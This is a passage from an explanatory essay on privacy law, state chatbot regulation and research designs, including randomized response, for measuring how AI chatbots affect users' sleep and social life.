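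HIPAA, the main federal health-privacy law in the US, covers health providers, insurers and their contractors, but usually not consumer chatbots. Washington State's My Health My Data Act fills part of the gap. It covers health information that a company infers from other data, and requires consent to collect it unless the company needs it for something the customer asked for. Selling it requires a separate signed authorization, though a transfer in bankruptcy doesn't count as a sale if it otherwise complies with the act. The act also exempts public-interest research overseen by an ethics board, which favors studies with outside review over private monitoring.

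Newer laws deal with chatbots directly. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has a similar rule and also requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. JCOTS counted 16 states that had passed chatbot laws in 2026 by the end of July. Most of these laws are aimed at emotional and relational risks such as dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking.

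From July 2027, California will also require each operator to report annually how many times it referred users to crisis services. These figures will be hard to interpret because a rise could mean that more users are in danger, that detection has improved or that false alarms have increased. The count also won't show whether the referrals helped.

None of the laws described here requires a developer to find out whether its users are sleeping less or seeing fewer people.

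### Who else could do it

Outside researchers have several ways to measure these effects, which differ mainly in how much they depend on the company.

| Arrangement | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users donate their data | Needs no permission from the company | Donors may be unusual, and nobody assigned their versions |
| Independent panel | Can compare rival products and record a baseline | Expensive, and can't randomize hidden features |
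| Public institute | Can follow people for years | Depends on government funding and priorities |
| Audited access to company data | Covers all users and real experiments | The company supplies the data |
| Data stay on the user's device | Little for anyone to sell or leak | Less precise and harder to check |

Sehgal and colleagues have already linked donated ChatGPT histories to a depression questionnaire. The GDPR gives Europeans a right to a copy of their data, which they could then donate. But a chat history can also contain other people's secrets, such as what a user wrote about her sister's divorce.

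An independent panel can follow people who switch from one company's chatbot to another's, or who stop using chatbots. A public institute could run such a panel for a decade, much as governments run health surveys. The UK AI Security Institute studied outages using public posts. A standing panel would have let it see how people slept on the nights of the outages.

Outsiders can sometimes have a large effect without a company's help. NYU's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026) reports that an independent study of Instagram came up in a New Mexico trial that ended with a $375 million award against Meta. Two of the study's three authors were key witnesses.

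Audited access is more powerful, but companies may resist it. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms. Platformer noted that the EU accused Meta and TikTok in October 2025 of failing to give researchers the access they were due.

The last option is to leave the data on people's phones and collect deliberately unreliable answers. This is a version of *randomized response*, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. Suppose a developer wants to know how many users slept less than five hours last night. Each phone tosses a virtual coin. On heads it reports the truth, and on tails it tosses again and reports "yes" or "no" at random. If 10% of users really slept that little, the share of "yes" reports will be:

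0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%

The developer can work backward from 30% to 10%. But if Nora's phone reports "yes", there is only a 25% chance that she had a short night, so the developer learns little about her.

The coin tosses make the estimate less precise. With 100,000 people, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, compared with about 0.1 if every report were truthful. Getting back to 0.1 would take roughly nine times as many people. The protection also weakens if the phone reports every night with new tosses, because someone who always sleeps badly will gradually stand out. And the method can't correct the error when a phone wrongly records chatting in bed as lost sleep.

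For comparing versions of a chatbot, it seems best to split the work between the developer and an outside institute. The developer would randomly assign the versions and give each volunteer a random code. The institute would collect the sleep data and survey answers under those codes, without access to the chats, and would have the right to publish whatever it found. The developer would learn how users of each version were doing on average, but not how any individual was doing, and would have no sleep data to sell if it went bankrupt. The institute would still need to delete the individual records after a set time, since it could be hacked or lose its funding.
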